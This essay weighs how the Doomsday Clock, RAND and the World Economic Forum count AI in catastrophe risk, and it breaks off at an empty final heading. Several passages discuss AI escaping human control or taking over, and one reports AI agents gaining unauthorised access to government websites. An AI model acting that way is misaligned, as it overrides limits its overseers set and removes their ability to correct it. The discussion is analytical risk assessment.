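# Should AI count as a cause of human-made catastrophe in expert risk indices?

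## What does it mean to count something in a catastrophe risk index?

A catastrophe risk index is a published assessment that combines several large dangers into a single number, ranking or table. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it closer to midnight than ever before in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Others are the risk ranking in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) and the comparison of six dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND, an American policy research organisation, produced for the US government. The Clock, the oldest of the three, covered only nuclear weapons in 1947. All three now cover artificial intelligence (AI), though in different ways. Whether they should depends partly on what their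 makers mean by a catastrophe and by a cause of one.

### Catastrophe and existential risk

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or sets civilisation back worldwide. How large a share is a matter of convention. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster risk office, defines it as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or a change in humanity's course from which recovery is still possible. Stauffer and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure arbitrary and note that some researchers prefer 25 per cent together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They put the toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million deaths, around 0.1 per cent of humanity, so a global catastrophe in their sense would have to be at least a hundred times larger.

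Other thresholds are much lower. Willis and colleagues discuss a definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 10 per cent threshold is eighty times as many deaths, or about 800 million in a world population of about eight billion. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets the lower definition. Read literally, so does heart and circulatory disease, which kills more than 20 million people every year, and Willis and colleagues conclude that the definition must be meant for new and sudden events. The World Economic Forum's threshold is lower still. Its survey defines a "global risk" as anything that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". An AI-assisted cyberattack that wrecked several large economies but killed few people could therefore count in one index and not in another, even if both relied on the same facts.

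An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work prompted much of the academic research on the subject, included both outcomes in his definition. Willis and colleagues recount one of his examples of a future that humans survive but never recover from, which involves a "badly programmed" superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the law behind the RAND study, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction only. Under that definition, Bostrom's AI scenario would not be an existential risk, though it could still count as a global catastrophe. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the extinction-only definition, in part because humanity will inevitably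 die out eventually. Extinction also has to be defined, and some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

### Hazards, drivers and amplifiers

A hazard is the event or process that does the harm, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. A driver is anything that changes the probability or severity of a catastrophe, whether or not it does the harm itself. An amplifier, which some writers call a threat multiplier, is a driver that makes another hazard more likely or more severe.

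When a block of flats catches fire, the fire is the hazard. A smoke alarm is a driver, and a beneficial one, because it reduces deaths. A neighbour's habit of propping open the fire doors is an amplifier, because it hurts nobody on an ordinary day but lets a fire spread between floors. A leaking gas pipe is harder to classify. It can act as an amplifier by feeding a fire that began elsewhere, but it can also be a hazard itself by suffocating someone without any fire. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether it only amplifies other hazards, like the propped-open doors, or can also be a hazard itself, like the gas pipe.

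People who compile indices already draw this distinction, though not always in these words. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats the spread of autocratic government as an amplifier, describing it as "not in itself an existential threat" but a "threat accelerant", because it makes nuclear, climatic and technological dangers harder to reverse. Stauffer and colleagues asked specialists which of the 302 hazards in a UN catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe. Respondents pointed to climate change and AI, which the catalogue lacked, probably because each combines many separate hazards or is still emerging. Stauffer and colleagues then labelled climate change an amplifier and put AI in both roles.

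### Four kinds of assessment

According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts sets the Doomsday Clock by consulting colleagues and agreeing on one time for the whole world.

The World Economic Forum, the foundation that hosts the yearly Davos meeting, surveys more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government and civil society about 33 risks. It uses their answers to rank the risks by severity over the next two years and the next ten.

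In RAND's study, Willis and colleagues compare six hazards by asking the same questions about each: how it might unfold, what harm it would do, whether it is growing, and how good the evidence is. Harm covers deaths and damage to ecosystems, economies, governments, and people's ability to run their own lives. They list the answers side by side in a table and do not add them into a total.

Forecasting tournaments produce probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

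Strictly speaking, an index is a score that a fixed formula produces from stated components. With a consumer price index, for example, anyone who has the prices and the formula gets the same answer. Only the World Economic Forum's ranking comes close to that, because it gives each risk a severity score. But those scores rest on opinions, and they rank the risks separately rather than combining them into one score for the whole world. The tournament's medians are also calculated, but each one summarises what many people think about a single question and doesn't combine several dangers. The Clock does combine them, but without a formula. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, quotes John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, as saying that the setting is "not a numerical answer we got by running some sort of equation". "Index" is therefore a loose term for all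 four, but a convenient one, since anyone who compiles such an assessment has to decide what to do about AI.

There is also a case against having a single score. The Scientific American piece objects that the Clock's dangers run on different timescales. A nuclear war could be over in hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a "minute" on the dial has no fixed meaning. Willis and colleagues argue more carefully for a similar view. Their six dangers arise from such different processes, and are supported by such different kinds of evidence, that comparing them by probability alone "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The drawback is that their table provides no common measure for a reader who must divide a budget between pandemics and AI.

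### Three questions about AI

"Should AI count?" combines three questions: whether the assessment should include AI, in what role, and with what weight. A component's weight is its share of influence on the overall result.

The RAND study shows how the first two can differ. Congress had asked for an assessment of risks from the "use and development of emerging technologies", without naming any. Willis and colleagues chose to include AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things, including viruses). They put synthetic biology under pandemics, the hazard it would worsen, but gave AI its own chapter and row. They could likewise have put AI's contribution to nuclear war under nuclear war. The World Economic Forum treats "technological acceleration" as a driver, in the terms above. It describes this as a structural force, separate from its list of 33 risks, that can give rise to new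 ones.

The choice of role matters when an assessor adds up the risks. If AI makes nuclear war somewhat more likely, the assessor can record the extra danger in the nuclear row or the AI row. Recording it in both and then adding the rows would raise the index twice for the same harm, an error called double counting.

Whether to count AI is a separate question from how much weight to give it. Someone who thinks AI does no catastrophic harm by itself could consistently give it a heavy weight because it affects nuclear, biological and cyber dangers all at once. It is also consistent to accept AI as a hazard in its own right but give it almost no weight, on the grounds that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the coming decade. Critics are mistaken when they treat thin evidence for AI-caused extinction as a reason to leave AI out entirely, because that also excludes its amplifying effects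 on other dangers. Campaigners make a different mistake when they treat AI's presence on a list as proof that experts fear it as much as nuclear war. The Clock has no formula to inspect, so nobody outside the board can tell how much weight AI receives.

### Why "human-caused" matters

Two of RAND's six dangers, supervolcanoes and asteroid and comet impacts, fall outside the subject of human-made catastrophe. The other four are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI. Willis and colleagues report that an object about three kilometres across strikes the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, and that a supereruption occurs roughly once in 15,000 years. These estimates are based on geological records and, for asteroids and comets, on observations of the sky. Government decisions made this year will not change how often either event happens.

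Human-made dangers have no such steady rate. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80 per cent, and Willis and colleagues observe that the level of risk can change rapidly because human decision-makers influence it. They say the same of AI, where the likelihood of catastrophe depends partly on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems. An index of human-made risk is therefore hard to check, because the people who compile it usually hope to change what others do. If they succeed, the catastrophe doesn't happen, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

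People also take these risks to get something they want. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after accounting for a technology's benefits and any precautions. The idea is of little use for asteroids, which offer no benefits, but it applies directly to AI.

The human origin of a danger can also be a reason for hope. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says of the dangers it follows that "because humans created them, we can control them". That is at least a reasonable starting point for nuclear arsenals, but it is disputed for AI, because one feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

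The line between natural and human-made catastrophes is blurry. A pandemic can begin with an animal virus or in a laboratory, and Stauffer and colleagues argue that human choices shape disaster risk of every kind. Nobody causes a volcanic eruption, for example, but governments decide how much food to store, which affects how many people die. For the purpose of an index, a catastrophe is human-made if people set off the hazard, since they influence the death toll in either case.

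### AI systems and AI agents

Willis and colleagues use "AI" for computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising speech, solving problems and making decisions at or near the human level. Much of the present debate concerns one family of these systems, large language models. Developers build such a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse certain requests. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it, because nobody writes its behaviour as a set of rules. The same model may draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry paper. It may also fluently state something false, which engineers call hallucination.

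An AI agent is a model that someone has given a goal and connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Calling it an agent doesn't imply that it is conscious or has wishes. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or someone intervenes. For example, an agent can search for a cheap flight, fill in the form and pay, whereas a chatbot can suggest where to look and then wait while a person decides what to do. An operator can run many copies of an agent at the same time, often without approving each step.

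When a chatbot contributes to harm, a person has usually read its answer and acted on it. An AI agent may take a harmful step that no person chose or saw, which makes it harder to say whether AI was itself the hazard or only worsened a danger that people created.

The most serious scenarios usually involve artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about where that threshold lies and how close current systems are to it. In their chart of the six dangers, Willis and colleagues plot AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned" general intelligence, a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Stauffer and colleagues caution that AI's effects may become global and pervasive before anyone builds a superhuman system.

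## How does the Doomsday Clock count AI?

The Doomsday Clock does not score AI separately. Each year the Bulletin's Science and Security Board discusses AI together with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, agrees on one time for all of them, and publishes a statement explaining its choice. Readers have to infer how the board counts AI by comparing those statements and listening to its members. The board has changed its wording on AI in each of the last two years, and its chair has given an estimate of the danger that few readers would guess from the statements.

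### From seven minutes to 85 seconds

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, helped found the Bulletin in 1945. It introduced the Clock two years later, at seven minutes to midnight, and for decades the hand followed the nuclear arms race. The hand reached two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Arms control agreements moved it back to 12 minutes in 1963 and again in 1972. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, it stood at 17 minutes, still its farthest from midnight. Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan brought it forward to nine minutes in 1998. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, went over the main settings with the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, in February 2026.

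In 2007 the board moved the Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five, and for the first time cited climate change as a reason alongside nuclear weapons. Biological threats and what the Bulletin calls "disruptive technologies" also became part of the yearly review. AI was added under the technology heading, though the date is less clear. It was well established by January 2024, when the board put AI in the title of its technology section. That was the first statement after a full year of public use of ChatGPT. A year later, the board introduced the subject with "As in years past".

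The Doomsday Clock moved to two minutes to midnight in 2018, 100 seconds in 2020, 90 in 2023, 89 in January 2025 and 85 on 27 January 2026. When Shapira listed the reasons for these moves, he named North Korean weapons tests, climate change, the war in Ukraine and worsening international politics, but not AI. Holz called this "a very good summary", though he said it left out a lot of detail.

News reports of the 2026 setting gave AI more prominence. Dunham's Reuters report, *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*, listed "AI worries" among the factors behind it. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) included AI and disinformation among the major threats that had worsened. Both reports are fair accounts of the board's statement, but neither they nor the statement specify how many of the year's four seconds,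 if any, were due to AI.

### How the board agrees on a time

Holz described the procedure to Shapira. Specialists first work in separate groups, and each group writes papers on the dangers in its field. The whole board then meets, and the groups present the past year's events and their concerns. Members also talk to many people outside the board and consult the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. They mainly ask whether things got better or worse over the past year across all the ways civilisation could end. They discuss this until they reach a consensus, judge where the present stands in the Clock's history, and settle on one time.

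Holz uses "midnight" to mean the end of civilisation, in which some people might survive, but without electricity, phones or functioning governments. That is closer to a global catastrophe than to human extinction, so a danger doesn't have to threaten everyone's life to belong on the Clock. The board has publicly questioned whether AI is "existential". If members meant that word strictly, they were holding AI to a higher standard than the Clock requires.

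"There's no math involved," Holz said of the procedure, and he would like to change that. He is working on what he calls a doomsday equation, with a term for each danger, a starting estimate for each term, and further terms for how the dangers affect one another. He has found that estimating each danger separately gives reasonable-sounding numbers, but that even mild links between them change the result radically. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each year nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a catastrophe caused by AI alone has a 0.1 per cent chance. If AI also raises the chance of nuclear war to 1.3 per cent, its indirect contribution is three times its direct one, and an assessor who looked only at AI acting alone would miss most of its effect.

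The board's focus on the past year also affects how AI appears in its statements. Holz told Shapira that the board tries to avoid making too many predictions and looks instead at what has happened. That approach easily covers a war, an expired treaty or a record temperature, but not a future AI system escaping human control. The board can count early signs, such as worrying behaviour in present systems, but the central fear remains a forecast. This focus on past events, rather than the members' opinion of the danger, may be part of the reason that loss of control gets so little space in the statements.

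Holz also said of the dangers on the board's list, "We treat them all equally because they're all equally a concern." He seems to be describing how the board presents the dangers, which is to avoid naming one as the only worry. He can't mean that each danger supplies the same share of the 85 seconds, because the process doesn't use numbers. The space each danger gets in the board's statement is a crude measure of concern, but it's one of the few that outsiders have, and in 2026 the space wasn't equal. After the introduction, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave two paragraphs to nuclear weapons, then two to climate change and two to biology. AI got one paragraph of its own and part of a biology paragraph.

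### The wording on AI, 2024 to 2026

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board reported that some "respected experts" feared that rapid progress in AI could pose existential risks. The board called this "highly contested", since other experts thought the idea speculative and a distraction from the harm that AI was already doing.

The board then added its own argument that AI can only be a physical threat through a link to a device that can change the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the result would threaten humanity, but the threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". Whether or not this is the right way to assign blame, the argument was already a weak reason for calm, and the board gave evidence against it in the same paragraph. It described a laboratory in which robots connected to language models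 had made new materials, and it warned that people might make the bad decision to put AI in control of important physical systems.

The board revised this passage for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025). In 2024 it had attributed the phrase "highly speculative" to other experts, but in 2025 it used the phrase itself to describe the idea that AI could be an existential threat "on its own". That sounds more dismissive, but the board added in the same sentence that the dangers, "existential or otherwise, will increase" with each generation of models.

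The board also changed its argument about physical links. It now accepted that AI could also harm the physical world through "decisions that humans make about that world". This is a significant concession, because it means a system with no access to any machine could still cause a disaster by misleading or persuading the people who control the machines.

In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dropped the whole passage, including the argument about physical links, and no longer called the existential threat from AI contested or speculative. The board's main statement instead listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among apocalyptic dangers, alongside nuclear weapons, a warming climate and misused biotechnology. The next sentence referred to "these existential risks". Read literally, that makes AI an existential risk, which the board had not said in either of the two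 previous years.

The word "potential" weakens the claim, and AI is the only item on the list with that qualifier. But the word doesn't necessarily mean that the board thinks the threat is small. Holz used the same phrase in his interview, right after saying that there was "a huge risk here".

When the board discusses particular harms, it mostly describes AI acting through something else:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
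|---|---|---|---|
| War | Wide use in intelligence and training; weapons that pick targets without human intervention | Targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East; Russian plans for AI in nuclear command | AI advice in nuclear decisions; too much reliance on "black-box systems" |
| Biology | A need for agreed rules on biotechnology | Help for terrorists or states in designing biological weapons | Design of new pathogens to which people have no effective defence |
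| Information | Corruption of public debate, which hampers the response to other dangers | False information that is easier to spread and harder to detect | Disinformation campaigns with far greater reach |
| Regulation | First steps by many countries, which the board welcomed | Further first steps, again welcome | Repeal of a US order on AI safety; pressure on the European Union to weaken its law |

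The last row shows the clearest change for the worse between 2025 and 2026. In both earlier years, the board began its remarks on regulation with the word "Fortunately". By 2026, the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and the board blamed the administration for putting innovation ahead of safety. The board's question about the past year is well suited to detecting this kind of change.

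The board's recommendations also suggest that it sees AI mainly as an amplifier of other threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ended the 2026 statement with four proposals, two of which mention AI. One is for cooperation to reduce the chance that people use AI to create biological threats. The other is for talks between the United States, Russia and China on military AI, especially in nuclear command. Neither deals with the possibility of an AI system escaping its makers' control.

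### Does the board apply one standard?

The board's treatment of autocratic government offers a way to check this. The board regards autocracy as an accelerant of other dangers, not an existential threat in itself, and leaves it off its list of existential risks. The test therefore seems to be whether something could destroy civilisation by itself or only by way of another danger.

The board lists AI but not autocracy, even though AI would also have failed the same test, judging only by the harms the board describes in 2026. An AI-designed pathogen would kill through a pandemic, and AI advice to a nuclear commander would kill through nuclear war. Disinformation does damage by preventing governments from dealing with other threats, which is almost exactly what the board says about autocracy.

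One defence is that the Clock measures vulnerability to disasters caused by "man-made technologies", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement says in its opening. That explains why it treats AI, a technology, differently from autocracy, a form of government. But it also makes the list one of subjects the board covers rather than things that could each end civilisation. Climate change is probably there on similar terms. Holz conceded to Shapira that climate change "just in and of itself" is not on the level of full nuclear war over the coming decades, but said it was important because it makes the other risks much worse.

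A better defence is that AI could pass the test, because a superintelligent system that nobody could control might destroy civilisation without involving any other hazard. Holz says board members have this in mind. But the case for listing AI then depends on a danger that the 2026 statement never mentions.

The board's treatment of mirror life makes the omission harder to explain. Mirror life means bacteria or other cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has created such a cell, but scientists from nine countries warned in December 2024 that one might escape the normal checks on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. The board relied on expert warnings and a plausible mechanism when it described mirror life in 2026 as a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth".

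Biologists have a fairly exact explanation of why mirror bacteria would be dangerous, which is that nothing in nature has evolved to eat them or compete with them. Holz finds the equivalent steps for AI less clear. He agreed with Shapira that people might build a system they couldn't turn off, but said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen next. That could justify more caution about AI than about mirror life. It doesn't explain why the board describes the mirror-life risk fully and the AI risk not at all, especially after discussing the AI risk openly in 2024 and 2025.

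### What Holz and Bronson have said

In February 2024, a few weeks after the board had called the existential risk from AI "highly contested", Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said, "We're not yet convinced that it's existential." Shapira played a clip of the remark to Holz two years later. Bronson explained that the board was not convinced that AI was more than a tool that people still controlled. She also said that the Bulletin had taken the AI leaders' warnings seriously very early on, because scientists alarmed by their own invention were "very familiar to us".

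Holz's own estimate in the 2026 interview is much more alarming. Shapira asked him for the probability that by 2050 people would have lost control of a misaligned superintelligent AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs). Holz said he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent", but that the uncertainties were large and the true figure might be much higher.

This number is an estimate of loss of control, and Holz gave no figure for how often loss of control would end in catastrophe. Later in the conversation, Shapira restated it as the chance of AI killing everyone. Holz did not correct this, although a few minutes earlier he had declined to claim that loss of control would mean "we're all doomed".

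He separately estimated the chance that civilisation would end, from any cause, over roughly a century. He would be shocked if it were below 20 per cent, and thought the most likely values were around 30 or 40 per cent, perhaps up to 50. The two estimates cover different events and periods, so dividing one by the other doesn't give AI's share of the danger. As a rough illustration, if half of all losses of control ended civilisation, AI would contribute 5 to 10 percentage points by 2050, a substantial part of his total.

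Bronson and Holz do not directly contradict each other, because she was describing the board's collective view in 2024 and he was giving a personal view in 2026. Holz added that his number would probably have been different five years earlier. He said the board had argued partly about whether "AI risk" should mean a threat multiplier or only the superintelligence scenario, and about how likely that scenario was compared with nuclear war in the next decade or two. The board can estimate nuclear risk from its history, he said, whereas AI has a "cloud of uncertainty" around it.

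Shapira objected to the word "convinced", arguing that to someone who thinks in probabilities, a danger never switches from unproven to proven, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster is already serious. Holz called this fair, but explained that the Bulletin has to produce one number and a clear message, without room for a range of probabilities. That reasonably explains the Clock face, but the statement behind it runs to many pages and could easily include a sentence on loss of control.

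At least one other board member takes the danger seriously. Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control specialist, called the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Shapira read this out and asked Holz whether he basically agreed. Holz said yes, and added that the board's statement also called for governments to act. The views of two members don't establish a consensus, and the board has not explained why it dropped its earlier doubts. It may have changed its mind or been unable to agree on what to say instead.

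### Has a wider Clock weakened the nuclear warning?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the wider scope in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He pointed out that the hand was farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 2007, partly because the Bulletin had by then expanded "doomsday" to include climate change. The example is a little unfair, since the crisis lasted less than two weeks and ended before anyone could reset the Clock. But he is right that nobody can use the hand to compare nuclear danger across the whole period. It now stands at 85 seconds to midnight, compared with 120 in 1953, but that doesn't show that nuclear war is more likely now.

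Holz answers that the dangers can't be separated in this way. Climate change could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes and cause wars over water and farmland, and one of those wars could become nuclear. He argues that all the other risks are much higher in a world with climate change than in the same world without it. He also sees a common cause in the breakdown of international cooperation, which is needed to address every danger on the list.

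That is a good argument for studying the dangers together but a weaker one for reporting only their combined effect, because a board that understood the links could still publish a separate judgement on each danger. Shapira suggested a table translating the Clock's time into a probability, and Holz said he loved the idea.

It is hard to establish whether the Clock's wider scope has drawn attention away from its nuclear warning. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Holz complained that most people "didn't even notice". Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), an interview with the Bulletin's editor John Mecklin, opens with a similar complaint that most people rarely think about nuclear war. Someone who believes the Clock has been diluted could cite both remarks, but the public might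 have ignored the treaty's expiry just as much if the Clock had covered only nuclear risk.

As the board now describes AI, including it in the Doomsday Clock dilutes the nuclear warning less than including climate change does, because one of the board's main worries about AI is its use in nuclear command. The objection that AI dilutes the warning would be stronger if the board began to count loss of control over AI as a separate hazard.

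### Seconds, hours and decades

The hand also has little room left to move. In 1991 it was 17 minutes from midnight, 12 times its present distance. The move from seven minutes in 1947 to two minutes in 1953 covered 300 seconds, while the moves since 2020 total 15. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hand by one second in 2025, it argued that the world was already so close to catastrophe that people should take even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger.

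This amounts to saying that each second represents more danger now that the hand is near midnight. The board hasn't said how much more, so nobody can tell whether the four seconds of 2026 represent a greater rise in danger than the minutes of 1953. A defined scale, such as those scientists use in which each step stands for a tenfold increase, would avoid this problem. The hand is also so close to midnight that the board could move it only a short way if it decided next year that loss of control of AI was as likely as Holz thinks.

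The Bulletin also replies that people can turn the clock back. "Really, the Doomsday Clock is a symbol of hope," Holz says in Mother Jones' *Is AI pushing us closer to nuclear disaster?* (2026), because people have turned it back before. This argument works well for nuclear treaties, since governments can sign one and the board can respond the following January. It is less clear what would count as a comparable success for AI, though the board's proposed talks on military uses would be one candidate.

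The Scientific American piece discussed earlier objected that the Clock mixes dangers that unfold over hours with others that take a century. Holz and Shapira argued over a similar problem. Shapira thinks climate change can wait because fifty years of progress would produce better tools for cooling the planet. He said superintelligence, by contrast, might be only a few years away and that nobody knows how to control it. He thinks the world may continue to muddle through with nuclear weapons from year to year.

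Holz disagreed on both counts. The climate responds to emissions over decades, so by the time the worst effects appear, it is too late to reverse them quickly. He also thinks the world was lucky to survive the Cold War, with odds of "fifty-fifty" at best. His reply on climate suggests that fast and slow dangers should be compared by how much time remains to prevent them, not by how soon the harm will arrive.

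On that measure, AI could be very urgent if Shapira is right about when superintelligence will arrive, or less urgent if it takes decades, as Holz thinks possible. The Clock cannot show this disagreement.

### Does the board underplay AI?

Shapira mainly objected that a reader of the 2026 statement would never learn that the board's chair sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI. He said he couldn't recall the Bulletin ever explicitly acknowledging misalignment. Holz replied that the board certainly discusses it. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but it is one of the reasons the board describes AI as a growing concern. He expected the board to be more specific in future years.

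Holz also argued that the board's call for regulation implicitly covers the subject, because regulation would have to address questions such as whether an AI system has a kill switch. This is only partly convincing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did criticise the retreat from AI regulation in 2026, but its call for "appropriate governance" came in a passage about disinformation and social media. Holz seemed to recognise the gap, since he said that kill switches were "at least" what he had in mind when he read the document, and promised to reread it.

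His strongest reply was that the board shouldn't single out AI when nuclear war could begin within the hour. Nuclear weapons already exist, unlike superintelligence, and in several countries one person can order their use. Someone who accepts that reply could still ask the board to add a sentence about misalignment to its statement, since naming it wouldn't require ranking it above nuclear war.

### Since September 2026

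Holz's latest reported remarks on AI are stronger in tone than the January statement, but they are second-hand. They appear in 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news report of 27 September that cites an unnamed American outlet from two days earlier. According to the report, Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the power of the atom because it is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology. The headline goes further and calls AI the atomic bomb of our time. When the interviewer mentioned that some researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 per cent, Holz reportedly welcomed the world's being able to discuss such risks at last. The report doesn't quote him endorsing that figure or giving his own. Because the quotations are translated, they are better evidence of his general attitude than of his exact words. His remarks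 also don't commit the board to anything.

On 2 October, the Bulletin's website published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, in which Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could help to start a nuclear war by worsening people's errors of judgement, speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information. As in the recent statements, they present AI as dangerous because of its effect on another hazard. Herbert Lin was a member of the board in 2025, but the article gives the two writers' views and is not a decision by the board.

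The next setting will probably come in late January 2027. The last three were on Tuesdays (23 January 2024, 28 January 2025 and 27 January 2026), so 26 January is a reasonable guess. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was advertising the most recent date in its newsletter by 5 January. The board will have more to consider about AI than it did a year earlier. The Chinese report mentions AI agents that gained access to government websites without permission, company leaders who called for slower development, and an agreement between the United States and China to hold talks on superintelligence. The unauthorized access looks like a change for the worse, while the talks could count as an improvement.

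The 2027 statement may also have a different editor. Mecklin edited the statements from 2024 to 2026, and Salon reported in June that he was retiring after 15 years. A small change in the wording on AI could therefore reflect a new editor's style as easily as a new judgement by the board.

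## How do other expert assessments count AI?

Unlike the Doomsday Clock, four other assessments have a separate entry for AI or for part of it. RAND's researchers treat it mainly as an amplifier, and the World Economic Forum lists it as one of 33 risks. A briefing for the UN disaster office describes it as a process that underlies other hazards, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a private body, counts only its military use. Much of the difference comes from the groups' different aims, but they also disagree about loss of control.

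### RAND: an amplifier with its own row

Congress asked for an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, gave the job to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024). Small teams of researchers each assessed one danger, and Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI. The conclusions are the researchers' own and don't commit the department.

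Willis and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from the other five dangers because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". They say it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This could happen if someone deliberately used AI to cause a catastrophe, or if an AI system failed in a way that its operators didn't notice or couldn't correct.

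The Clock's board used a similar argument about physical effects in 2024, but Willis and colleagues gave AI its own row. The row also covers damage to economies, governments and critical infrastructure, and "human disempowerment", in which AI systems take control away from people. It therefore includes AI both as an amplifier and as a possible hazard.

This fits awkwardly with the study's own rules. The researchers meant to concentrate on each danger's direct effects, such as the people a nuclear explosion kills, and to give less attention to indirect ones. But an amplifier has almost no direct effects, so applying the rule strictly would have moved much of the AI chapter to the chapters on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

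### How good is the evidence in RAND's table?

RAND's summary table describes the quality of the evidence for each risk, and the evidence for AI is the weakest. Willis and colleagues found "little empirical evidence" about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, but scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well and have studied the indirect effects more than those of many other catastrophes.

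The table's entry for pandemics rests on strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but there is little evidence on the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. AI is therefore not the only human-made danger in the table with thin evidence. If thin evidence were a reason to leave AI out, it would also be a reason to leave out engineered pandemics, and few people propose doing that.

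Willis and colleagues chart 13 examples of catastrophe by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They list AI's effects on existing risks separately from unaligned general intelligence, just as they separate natural pandemics from deliberate ones. They placed the examples by judgement, so small differences in position mean little.

The split matters because the researchers base their advice to governments on these two scales. They recommend drawing up plans for the dangers with adequate evidence and funding research to reduce uncertainty about the rest. If AI had only one place on the chart, officials might put off safeguards for AI in nuclear command because nobody can yet model a superintelligence.

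### Why RAND did not centre its study on probabilities

The study's table includes some numbers, such as a chance of less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C, but none for AI or pandemics.

Willis and colleagues thought such different dangers were hard to compare by probability, and they had too little evidence for several of them. Supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, while AI is "entirely novel". Researchers often make up for missing data with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. Willis and colleagues doubt that this would work for very new dangers, because the specialists would have too little evidence to base their judgements on. They cite surveys of AI researchers, but only as a guide to opinion in the field.

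Their alternative is to describe each danger as a chain of events and examine the steps separately. In one of their examples, an AI system wrongly informs a commander that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles, and the commander orders retaliation. Scientists know a lot about what the weapons would do, and psychologists have studied how readily people trust automated advice, for instance in aviation. Researchers know much less about how often such a system would make that mistake in a real crisis. A single probability for the whole chain would hide these differences in knowledge. The chain also shows where people could intervene, perhaps by requiring a second source of information before anyone acts on a warning.

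The chapter is less convincing on AI takeover. The researchers call its likelihood unknowable over a period such as 100 years. For the next 30 years, they find "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur" and describe the scenarios as thought exercises. That sounds like a judgement that takeover is unlikely, but elsewhere in the study they warn that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability". By that rule, a lack of evidence doesn't show that the 30-year likelihood is small.

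Daniel Holz's personal estimate for loss of control doesn't strictly contradict RAND's finding, because the finding describes the state of the evidence. It also describes the evidence as of 2024, before AI agents gained unauthorised access to government websites.

### What RAND's assessment means for planning

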